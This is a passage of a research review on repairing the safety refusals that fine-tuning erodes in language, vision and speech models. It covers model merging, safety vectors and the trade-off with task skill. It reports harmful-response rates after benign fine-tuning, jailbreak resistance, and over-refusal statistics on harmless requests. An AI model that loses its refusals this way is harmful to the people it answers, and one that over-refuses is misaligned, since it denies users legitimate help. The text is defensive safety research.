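| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
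| Medical conversation | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The merged model did better than the fine-tuned one on both measures in all four tasks, as CLIP had on photographs. Across the three models in the study, merging raised the task score in nine of twelve cases and lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten. It also brought Llama's IFEval score nearly back to the original's.

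α was chosen by task score, so these results don't show the safest merge available. A smaller α would usually have given fewer harmful answers at some cost in task skill. The selection rule may also explain why two other methods of merging the same models, DARE and interpolation along a curved path, left Llama's harmful-response rate at 23% to 24% after medical training. Choosing by task score may have given the fine-tuned model a larger share in those merges.

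Common ways of limiting overfitting during training did not reliably help. After reasoning training, Llama's harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI was 12.4%, but it was 30.7% with weight decay, which shrinks weights, and 36.0% with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The researchers chose these settings by task score as well.

### RESTA: adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), which leaves the new training at full strength and adds a correction:

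repaired = fine-tuned + γ × safety vector

safety vector = aligned model − unaligned copy

The unaligned model could in principle be the same model just before its safety training, but developers usually train models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so subtracting an earlier version would mix the two qualities. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead make an unaligned copy by fine-tuning the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. Both models are about equally helpful, so helpfulness should mostly cancel in the subtraction. RESTA therefore subtracts a task vector for harmful behaviour, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted one for toxic comments.

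The scale γ sets the strength of the repair. Suppose that fine-tuning made a useful change to the model and also removed λ times the safety vector. After the repair, the loss that remains is

(λ − γ) × safety vector

The repair is exact when γ = λ. A smaller γ leaves some of the loss, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than the aligned original, which could cause over-refusal. λ cannot be observed directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

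Their main test was CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as judge. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. The table shows models they trained with LoRA on five kinds of data.

| Training data | Harmful answers, fine-tuned (%) | Harmful answers, with RESTA (%) | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
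| Chinese instructions | 36.0 | 15.0 | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| English instructions | 33.2 | 13.5 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Programming | 46.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 31.1 | 10.5 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

RESTA cut the average harmful-response rate from 33.6% to 13.2%, which is still six times the original model's rate. It also lost about a fifth of the average gain in task score from fine-tuning. The programming loss was two problems out of 164, so differences on individual tasks mean little. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, RESTA cut the average harmful-response rate from 22.2% to 4.7% and barely changed task scores.

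The repairs could probably have been stronger. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for the model trained on Chinese instructions, its task performance stayed close to the fine-tuned model's up to γ = 1, and its safety rose to match that of the original Llama 2.

The DARE variant applies DARE to the fine-tuning changes at a drop rate of 30%, then adds the safety vector. With LoRA, this lowered the average rate only slightly further, from 13.2% to 12.2%. DARE without the safety vector left the rate at 31.5%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the vector.

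The 100 questions used to create the unaligned copy also came from CatQA, so testing on CatQA favours the method. On three other sets of harmful questions, the DARE variant reduced the LoRA models' average rate from 18.6% to 5.1%, so the vector also works on questions that weren't used to create it. It works less well in other languages. On the Vietnamese version of CatQA, RESTA reduced the LoRA models' rate from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama 2.

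### LSSF: keeping part of the safety vector

The effect of adding a safety vector depends on what else the vector contains, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose one weight holds the new task and the other holds refusals, with values of (0, 1) in the aligned original and (1, 0.4) after fine-tuning. Averaging the two models at α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.7), which restores half of the lost refusals but loses half of the task. Adding 0.6 times a pure safety vector, (0, 1), to the fine-tuned model gives (1, 1), which restores refusals fully and keeps the whole task. If the vector also carries an unwanted change, as in (−0.3, 1), the result is (0.82, 1), which restores refusals but loses 18% of the task.

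Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to remove that unwanted part. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, keeps only some directions of the safety vector in each layer:

1. **Build the vector.** As in RESTA, the team trains an unaligned copy, here on 500 harmful questions and answers, and subtracts it from the aligned model.
2. **Find the strongest directions.** It runs 128 harmful questions, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and records each layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition sorts these outputs into perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest.
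3. **Choose how many to keep.** If a direction accounts for a share p of the outputs' total squared size, it contributes −p × log p to the entropy, a measure of how much information the directions hold. LSSF keeps the strongest directions until their contributions exceed a fraction η of the total.
4. **Project and add.** It removes everything in the safety vector outside these directions and adds the remainder to the fine-tuned model. Developers can also amplify the strongest directions.

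Suppose three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first contributes 31% of the entropy, and the first two together contribute 71%. With η = 0.5, LSSF keeps two directions, and with η = 0.9 it keeps all three. The number of directions kept varies by layer, which suits a model whose layers differ in how much they contribute to refusals.

The next table compares LSSF with RESTA on three tasks, two of which are sorting texts into categories. The last three columns show how often the model responded safely to CatQA. All figures are percentages except the medical task score, which is BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text.

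| Model and task | Task score, fine-tuned | With RESTA | With LSSF | Safe responses, fine-tuned | With RESTA | With LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 86 | 69 | 85 | 12 | 72 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yahoo questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 12 | 62 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical answers | 44 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 91 | 92 | 92 | 19 | 92 | 93 |
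| Qwen2.5 7B, Yahoo questions | 68 | 63 | 68 | 12 | 81 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical answers | 44 | 34 | 42 | 15 | 95 | 95 |

LSSF kept nearly all of the task skill in every row, while RESTA damaged Llama badly. But the comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues added the whole vector at γ = 1, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the training data, which explains the very low safety of the fine-tuned models. These results therefore apply more to deliberate or careless contamination than to harmless training.

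A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the projection itself helps. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Safe responses to one set of jailbreaks rose from 81% to 92%, but the IFEval score fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. They then projected the weight change from this training and added only the remaining part to the original model. Safety improved by the same amount, and IFEval stayed at 81.9%. Randomly dropping parts of the change with DARE instead left IFEval at 45.9%.

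LSSF needs little calibration data, since its results for Llama hardly changed between 64 and 512 questions. It also worked on Qwen models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. However, Zhou and colleagues report no over-refusal test. Their safety judge labels answers only as safe or unsafe, so their "refusal rate" can count a harmless but useless reply as a refusal.

### Comparing the repairs on one benchmark

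Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compared several repairs on four instruct models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics and on medical research questions. They tested two further methods that change only part of the fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, takes the difference between the aligned and the base model in each layer and projects the LoRA update onto it. SafeMERGE, their own method, uses the same difference only to choose layers. It computes

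ρ = cosine similarity between a layer's update and the projected update

and, where ρ falls below a threshold of about 0.7, averages the layer's LoRA update with one from a model trained on safety examples. Other layers keep their fine-tuning.

The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and task, calculated from the reported scores. DirectHarm is a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Task score | IFEval | Harmful answers on DirectHarm (%) |
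|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 60.7 | 61.8 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 70.3 | 61.4 | 23.2 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 70.3 | 61.5 | 12.0 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 60.7 | 13.4 |
| Averaging with the aligned original | 67.0 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 61.6 | 8.9 |

RESTA removed most of the added harm but also 83% of the gain in task score. Averaging removed slightly less harm and kept about two thirds of the gain. But in Farn and colleagues' experiments, averaging often raised the task score, probably in part because they chose α to maximise it. Fine-tuning barely affected IFEval scores here, so this comparison provides little evidence on whether merging restores instruction following.

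SafeMERGE did best, though its developers ran the comparison. Its results depend heavily on how it chooses layers. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved instead of in which direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics score dropped from 78.5% to 42.1% and its harmful-response rate rose from 8.8% to 17.4%. This supports the concern that distance from the original is a crude measure of damage.

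Other benchmarks are less favourable to repairs after training. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), fine-tuning left models with an average harmful-response rate of 54.1% across eight domains. Safe LoRA lowered it only to 53.7%, and two related methods lowered it to 46.8% and 43.6%. Mixing safety examples into the training lowered it to 2.0%. Safe LoRA's success also depends on the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that after Safe LoRA, the harmful-response rate was 0% for Llama 2 7B and 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who still controls the training should therefore probably mix in safety data first, just as experience replay beat merging in Hsiao and colleagues' speech model.

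The main comparison does not measure over-refusal. *SLIM* (2026) measures it for 11 merging methods, but these are general ways to combine models, not ways to repair one fine-tuned model. On Llama, the SLIM method refused 75.6% of 749 harmful prompts but also 16.3% of 940 harmless ones, the highest over-refusal rate of the 11. On Gemma, it refused 58.6% of the harmful prompts and 5.6% of the harmless ones. Counting over-refusal moved SLIM from first to second place on Llama.

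Adding refusals by weight arithmetic can have a similar drawback. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) changes only the small part of a network that causes refusals, one category of harm at a time. After the change for crime, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused 84.6% of harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.4% to 6.6%. After the change for sexual content, it refused 52.8% of harmful requests and 11.4% of harmless ones. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly fell, so a model can pass the usual tests of ability while refusing several times as many harmless requests as before.

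Averaging carries less of this risk than adding a vector. It moves the model towards the original text model, whose over-refusal rate a developer can measure in advance, while adding a vector can push the model past the original.

### Does the vector hold safety or general skill?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no separate part of the weights holds safety. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of an aligned or safety-tuned model and found the strongest directions in the difference. Keeping only the parts of a fine-tuning update along these directions made mathematics training more useful and harmful training more harmful than keeping the same amount along random directions. If the directions held safety, harmful updates should have depended on them more than useful ones. Instead, they seem to be directions in which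 any change has a large effect.

They then trained models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful, and removed the parts of the update along the same directions. Harmful behaviour and mathematical skill declined together. Removing random directions reduced harmful behaviour at a similar rate, with less loss of mathematical skill.

This challenges Safe LoRA most directly, because that method projects onto the same kind of difference. It affects SafeMERGE less, because SafeMERGE uses the difference only to pick layers and relies on a separate safety-trained model for the repair. Zhou and colleagues could reply that LSSF finds its directions in the model's responses to harmful questions, and that their IFEval result shows a large separation in practice. Their theoretical argument is weaker, because it assumes that changes that harm general skill don't appear among the strongest outputs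 on those questions, but the strongest directions could also include ordinary grammar or instruction following.

A repair can be useful without perfectly separating the two abilities, as long as it restores much of one while losing little of the other. The full vector sometimes does poorly by this standard, as the Llama results in both comparisons show, and selective methods do better. *TRACE* (2026) still finds a trade-off between safety and usefulness in all the repairs it groups together, including RESTA and Safe LoRA.

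### Do the repairs survive further training?

Merging restores refusals without changing what makes them fragile, so later fine-tuning could weaken them again. The rebound formula of Huang, Chen and Dong suggests that a repair could be easier to reverse if it brings back the same stock refusals. They did not test merged models, and the main experiments on RESTA and LSSF did not include fine-tuning after the repair.

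The repair is easy to repeat. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same safety vectors for every kind of training data, so a developer could store one and add it after each round of training. Each addition would need its own γ, however. If a round removed only 0.2 of the vector and the developer added 0.5, the model would end up 0.3 past its starting point, and repeating this over several rounds would make it more cautious.

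Retraining also takes little time and data. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models regain earlier alignment faster than they first learned it, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that 10 safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples. These results weaken the case for merging when a developer has even a little safety data, though merging needs no training run.

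### What the other model brings with it

Farn and colleagues warn that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from its aligned original. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to 9.1% of HEx-PHI requests before fine-tuning and 8.1% after training on tool use. Averaging the tuned model with the original raised the rate to 9.4%. The increase is about four requests out of 330, so it could be noise, but averaging can't be expected to make the result much safer than the safer of the two models.

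Merging in a model with better safety training can get past that limit. SafeMERGE gave harmful responses 8.9% of the time on average, compared with 12.2% for the original, because its safe updates came from extra safety training. The repaired model then depends on the quality of that extra data, and any bias or unsafe habit in the data enters the merge too. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the second model for harmful answers and over-refusal before merging. Those tests should include jailbreaks, since Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct requests.

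## Do safety merges carry over to models that see or hear?

Merging restores refusals in text models, but there the harmful request arrives as text, the form in which the original model learned to refuse it. Vision-language models can also receive requests as images, and speech models can receive them as sound, forms that their text originals never handled. The closest evidence for speech comes from vision-language models, which researchers have merged with their text backbones to recover general ability and, in one team's work, to restore refusals. No published study appears to have tested merging as a safety repair in a speech model.

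### Vision training weakens refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to take in images. They froze the image encoder and trained the language model together with the connector, the counterpart of a speech model's adapter. Before training, they removed every example that a safety classifier or an image detector flagged.

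The model still lost most of its refusals. Its harmful-response rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on typed requests, and it was 96.2% on requests that came with an image. Its average score on seven general language tests stayed at 51.4%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the damage.

The same training cut needless refusals on XSTest from 68.0% to 19.6%. The original Llama 2 was extremely cautious, so averaging the vision-tuned model with it could bring back needless refusals along with useful ones.

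### Merging a vision-language model with its text backbone

The vision study closest to a speech merge measures only general ability. *Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) merged vision-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with their text originals, leaving the image encoder and connector unchanged. The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on seven language tests and six visual tests.

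| Language model inside the vision-language model | Language tests (%) | Visual tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-tuned, no merge | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| Text original put back (α = 0) | 62.9 | 48.6 |
| Weighted average | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| TIES | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| DARE | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| Neuron-Fusion, based on the weighted average | 61.9 | 63.9 |

The weighted average recovered 74% of the language loss and lost only 5% of the visual gain. For the same recovery, the quadratic one-weight example predicts a loss of about 24% of the new skill. The merge also did far better than those of Hsiao and colleagues, but the vision-language model replies only in text, so it is more like the animal-sound model than a model that speaks.

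Neuron-Fusion is Yu and Ananiadou's own method. They noticed that vision training changed a few neurons much more than the rest, and guessed that these neurons hold the new visual skill while many small changes elsewhere erode language ability. The method has three steps:

1. Add up the absolute weight changes of each neuron and mark the neurons with the highest totals.
2. Shrink or remove changes throughout the network, using an existing merging method.
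3. Restore the marked neurons' changes to their original strength.

On Llama 3, this added half a point of language accuracy to the weighted average without reducing visual accuracy. On Mistral, it added 0.9 points of language accuracy but lost 0.4 points of visual accuracy. These gains are small, and most of the improvement comes from the weighted average.

With the original text model put back, the model scored 0% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, and many of its failures were replies saying it couldn't see the image. A harmful-request test would count such a reply as safe. A merge that moves too far towards the text original could therefore seem to restore refusals when it has only made the model stop using images or audio.

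Yu and Ananiadou ran no refusal tests and left audio for future work. *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) applies merging to a related problem, in which a vision-language model forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones.

### A safety merge between two vision-language models

Lee and colleagues did test refusals, but they merged two vision-language models and left out the text original. Both models started from the vision-tuned Llama 2. They trained one further on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, and the other on ordinary conversations about images. If v stands for the shared starting weights, s for the change from safety training and c for the change from conversation training, their best merge was

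merged = v + 0.4 s + 0.6 c

This adds 40% of a safety vector, much as RESTA adds a fraction of one to a text model. Both models already had the connector, so every parameter in the merge had a counterpart. The team repeated the experiment with Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Backbone | Version | Harmful answers, typed (%) | Harmful answers, with images (%) | Visual tests (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
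|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Text original | 10.4 | – | – | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | Vision-tuned | 54.4 | 96.2 | 64.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 | Safety examples mixed into vision training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 64.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama 2 | Safety training afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 42.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 | Merged | 0.3 | 0.7 | 61.6 | – |
| Vicuna | Vision-tuned | 58.7 | 97.3 | 61.1 | 25.3 |
| Vicuna | Safety training afterwards | 1.0 | 1.1 | 39.9 | 92.8 |
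| Vicuna | Merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.4 | 31.1 |

Merging kept nearly all the safety of the safety-trained model. On Vicuna it also removed most of the needless refusals, which had reached 92.8%. On visual skill, the merged Llama 2 scored 2.7 points lower than the vision-tuned model, and the merged Vicuna scored 11.7 points lower.

Part of that drop in visual scores may not reflect a loss of visual ability. After safety training, Llama 2 scored 2.0% on MME, a visual test with two-choice questions, where guessing would score about 50%. The model was probably refusing or answering in a form that the scorer didn't accept. Its scores fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points on the other two visual tests. Lee and colleagues also seem to have chosen the 0.4 share using the same benchmarks they report, which would make the merged scores slightly optimistic.

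The result shows that merging can add refusals to a model that takes a new kind of input when its merging partner has already learned to refuse requests in that form. A text original has not had that training.

### Text safety and requests with images

Two other experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to testing whether a text original's refusals would cover images.

Researchers froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2, which earlier work had linked to refusing, and trained the rest of the model on images. The frozen layers kept the text original's exact weights, as they would in a merge with α set to 0 for those layers. The harmful-response rate fell from 58.6% to 41.3% on typed requests, but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on requests with images. Freezing other groups of layers didn't help on either kind of request.

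In a vision-language model built on Tulu 2, further preference training on text-only safety data cut the rate of harmful responses to typed requests from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the rate for requests with images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on a different dataset that included images lowered the two rates to 19.5% and 14.0%.

In both experiments, the text-side repair helped typed requests several times as much as other requests. Neither experiment involved a merge, and the frozen layers sat among layers that had changed, so the results are indirect evidence about what averaging with a text original would do.

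*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) measured refusals in ten newer vision-language models and found that they depend mainly on the typed question. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of directly harmful questions whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. But adding a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9% and raised Qwen3-VL-2B's.

The same study paired neutral typed questions with harmful images. The models refused 10% to 93% of the time for ordinary harmful pictures, and 61% to 100% when the picture contained harmful text. Refusal learned from text therefore seems to work better when the model can turn the new input back into words, which is mildly encouraging for speech because it consists of words.

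### Refusals of typed and spoken requests

In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) found documented safety evaluations for only 11 of 38 speech-capable models that follow instructions. They built their own test from harmful and stereotyping requests in five languages, which volunteers recorded in their own voices. In one version of each request the harmful content is spoken, and in another it is typed, with silence or background noise as the audio.

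The study tested eight models. The three proprietary models gave unsafe replies at most 3.1% of the time, while Voxtral, an open model, did so about a quarter of the time. Across the models, the rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Harmful behaviour was more common when the harmful content was spoken than when it was typed.

This comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because a short typed question accompanied each recording. A fully spoken request could give a different result. Savoldi and colleagues also did not compare the speech models with their text backbones, so we can't use the gap between typed and spoken requests to measure how much safety the speech training removed.

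The scoring separates refusals from replies that are "safe by accident", where the model misunderstands the request and answers something harmless. GPT-Realtime-2, the safest model overall, gave accidentally safe replies 9.9% of the time. A merge that damages a model's hearing could raise this rate and look like a safety improvement.

### Refusals before and after further speech training

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) report scores for three finished audio models before and after fine-tuning on harmless audio questions with the encoder frozen. They tested each model by playing it harmful requests from AdvBench in a synthetic voice. The table shows the harmful-response rate after training on half of one question set, chosen either at random or by taking the recordings that the model's own encoder placed closest to harmful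 requests.

| Model | Before (%) | After, random half (%) | After, closest half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 30.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.2 | 12.3 | 37.7 |

Harmless speech training can therefore remove refusals, as harmless text training can. The size of the loss is erratic. When Kimi-Audio trained on a random three quarters of the set, its rate of answering harmful requests rose to 32.7%. When it trained on a quarter chosen because its wording resembled harmful requests, the rate reached 87.1%.

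All three models could already process speech before the experiment, so the scores measure how further training changes a speech model's refusals. Judging a text merge requires knowing how the first round of speech training changed the text backbone's refusals, which the scores don't measure.

In the "before" column, these models refused most spoken requests. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's text safety training, without any spoken safety data to reinforce it. If they are right, text refusals can carry over to spoken input fairly well, though we can't tell from the column how much of their original strength remained.

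They analysed the models' internal states and found that fine-tuning weakened refusal mechanisms in the late layers, though the models still detected harmful content. Merging looks promising here. The encoder didn't change, so the damage lies in the language model, and averaging that model with its version from before fine-tuning would move it back towards one that refused spoken requests. Farn and colleagues did the equivalent in text. Roh and colleagues tested two other defences: training on the recordings least similar to harmful requests, and adding a written safety instruction to the prompt. Both brought harmful answers close to zero, and the written instruction requires no change to the weights.

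### The safety scores of Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports the most detailed safety results for a speech model whose training includes a merge with its text original. All the tests below use spoken input and written output.

| Test | Previous release (3.0) | Version 3.1 | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to 939 harmful prompts (%) | 91.8 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| Safe replies to 2,726 Chinese prompts (%) | 83.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
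| Successful attacks over several turns, Chinese (%) | 80.5 | 26.0 | 42.0 |
| Successful attacks over several turns, English (%) | 63.5 | 23.5 | 30.0 |

The gains over several turns are large, but Alibaba built those two sets of 200 conversations itself. In a separate exercise, five human testers each held ten conversations with the model and adapted their approach to its replies. An automatic judge rated its behavior safe in 46 of the 50, compared with 48 for GPT-Realtime-2, a difference too small to rank the models.

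These scores can't be credited to the Core-Cocktail merge because several later stages could have improved refusals. Distillation from the text teacher could transfer the teacher's refusals directly, and the tool-use training includes tasks in which the right outcome is to refuse and give a reason. The developers write that controlled ablations would be needed to attribute changes to Core-Cocktail fine-tuning or any other stage. Their main safety table also omits scores for the source text model and the rate of needless refusals.

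### Three settings compared

| | Text model | Vision-language model | Speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely size of weight change | Usually small | Moderate | Ranges from small to very large |
| New parameters | None | Image encoder, connector | Encoder and adapter, or speech tokens; sometimes a speech head |
| How a harmful request arrives | Typed | Typed, in an image, or split between them | Spoken, sometimes with typed text |
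| Has the text original learned to refuse on this path? | Yes | Only for the typed part | Only for the typed part |
| Evidence on merging and refusals | Several studies | One study, merging two vision-language models | None found |

The evidence for the first row is indirect because these studies don't report weight changes on a common scale. National Taiwan University's speech model lost most of its written ability, while three of the four published speech models that Cuervo and colleagues measured lost very little. Llama 3 lost less than six points in Yu and Ananiadou's vision experiment. Under Song and Zheng's bound, merging is riskiest for the speech models that have changed most.

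Even a moderate change can matter for refusals. Lee and colleagues gave typed harmful questions to Llama 2 and its vision-tuned version and compared the hidden states. Cosine similarity was near 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in the layers linked to refusals, and about 0.2 in deeper layers.

The most important difference between vision and speech models is probably how the request reaches them. In many vision tests, the harmful words are still typed, so the text original's refusals can act on them. In a spoken conversation, every word comes through the encoder and adapter, or through speech tokens. SpeechCombine is an exception because it also reads a transcript, but it still trailed the cascade on TruthfulEval. Text input therefore doesn't guarantee that every learned behaviour survives, although that test measures truthfulness, not refusals.

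### Why typed refusals need not extend to speech

A refusal needs two things: the request has to produce an internal signal that marks it as harmful, and later layers have to turn that signal into a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when

w × h > 0.5

where h is the strength of the signal and w is how strongly the later layers respond to it. Suppose a typed harmful request gives h = 1. The same request in speech gives only h = 0.4, because the adapter's output doesn't quite match what typed words produce. Speech training has reduced w from 1 to 0.4. For simplicity, the merge leaves h unchanged.

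| Model | w | Typed harmful request | Spoken harmful request | Typed harmless request that sounds harmful (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-tuned | 0.4 | 0.40, answers | 0.16, answers | 0.16, answers |
| Merged at α = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70, refuses | 0.28, answers | 0.28, answers |
| Text original's weights (α = 0) | 1.0 | 1.00, refuses | 0.40, answers | 0.40, answers |
| Large safety vector added | 1.5 | 1.50, refuses | 0.60, refuses | 0.60, refuses |

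The merge restores refusals of harmful typed requests but not of harmful spoken ones, even when the language model returns fully to its original weights. Pushing w past the original with a large safety vector makes the model refuse harmful spoken requests, but it also makes the model refuse harmless typed ones. If spoken requests gave h = 0.8 instead, averaging at α = 0.5 would restore both kinds of refusal. Whether the merge works for speech depends on how closely speech reproduces the signal from typed words.

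Research on images supports both possibilities. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) finds that inputs with images produce internal states shifted away from those of text-only inputs, and that refusals learned on text don't transfer well to them. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the failure more specifically to a poor match between image and text states in the layers where refusals start. It proposes training the model to bring the two together, which would raise h in the example.

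A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal states that leads it to refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that directions computed from text alone also worked on images and video. Strengthening them raised Qwen3-VL's refusals on one video test by 59.4%. The method changes internal states while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, but the result suggests that the later layers can refuse a request whatever form it came in, if the refusal signal is amplified.

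Speech could be an easier case than images. Sternberg and colleagues found that the middle layers of a speech model often hold the text version of the spoken words, and the audio models that Roh and colleagues tested refused most spoken requests before fine-tuning. But merging might also weaken the harmful-content signal from speech by creating a mismatch between the adapter and the merged language model. The example leaves this out by holding h fixed.

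### The experiment that would test it

The experiment needs a text instruct model and a speech model trained from it. A speech model that replies in text and changed its backbone only through LoRA would be the simplest choice, because lowering the LoRA scale gives every merge weight exactly. The researchers should first confirm that speech training weakened refusals, since otherwise there is nothing to repair. They would then compare these versions:

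- **Averages with the text original**, at values of α from 0.9 down to 0. The α = 0 version shows the most that restoring the language model's weights can do.
- **A text safety vector**, built as in RESTA from the text model alone and added at several strengths.
- **A speech safety vector**, the weight change from training the speech model on spoken harmful requests paired with refusals, also added at several strengths. This follows the merge that worked for Lee and colleagues.
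- **Controls**: the unrepaired speech model, a random vector of the same size as each safety vector, and the unrepaired model with a written safety instruction, which any merge would have to beat to be worth making.

Each version would receive the same harmful requests as typed text, as speech, and as a transcript of the recording. If a model refuses the transcript but not the recording, the failure comes from the speech path, not from the recogniser's mistakes. Each version would also receive harmless requests that sound harmful, both typed and spoken. The same speakers should record both sets, because a speaker's voice affects how often models refuse needlessly. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of harmless requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one.

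The researchers should sort replies into refusals, harmful answers and answers that are safe by accident, and ask the model to transcribe each recording to check that it understood. They should also measure performance on speech recognition, spoken question answering and IFEval. They should choose α and the vector strengths using requests excluded from the final scores.

The main result would be the share of the loss that a merge recovers, calculated separately for typed and spoken requests:

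recovered share = (rate before merge − rate after merge) / (rate before merge − reference rate)

The reference for typed requests is the text original's harmful-response rate, and for spoken requests it is the rate of a cascade built on the text original. Suppose a merge cuts the typed rate from 30% to 10%, with a reference of 5%. It also cuts the spoken rate from 40% to 35%, with a reference of 6%. The merge has then recovered 80% of the typed loss but only about 15% of the spoken loss.

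Similar shares would mean that typed and spoken refusals depend largely on the same weights, and merging with the text original would be enough. If spoken refusals stayed low even at α = 0 but returned when the speech safety vector was added, restoring them would require spoken safety data, and a developer might as well train on that data directly.

With the 520 requests in AdvBench, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the test could detect a gap like the one in the example but not a difference of a point or two. Testing ten values of α in all three forms would require 15,600 replies, and none of the averages needs training.
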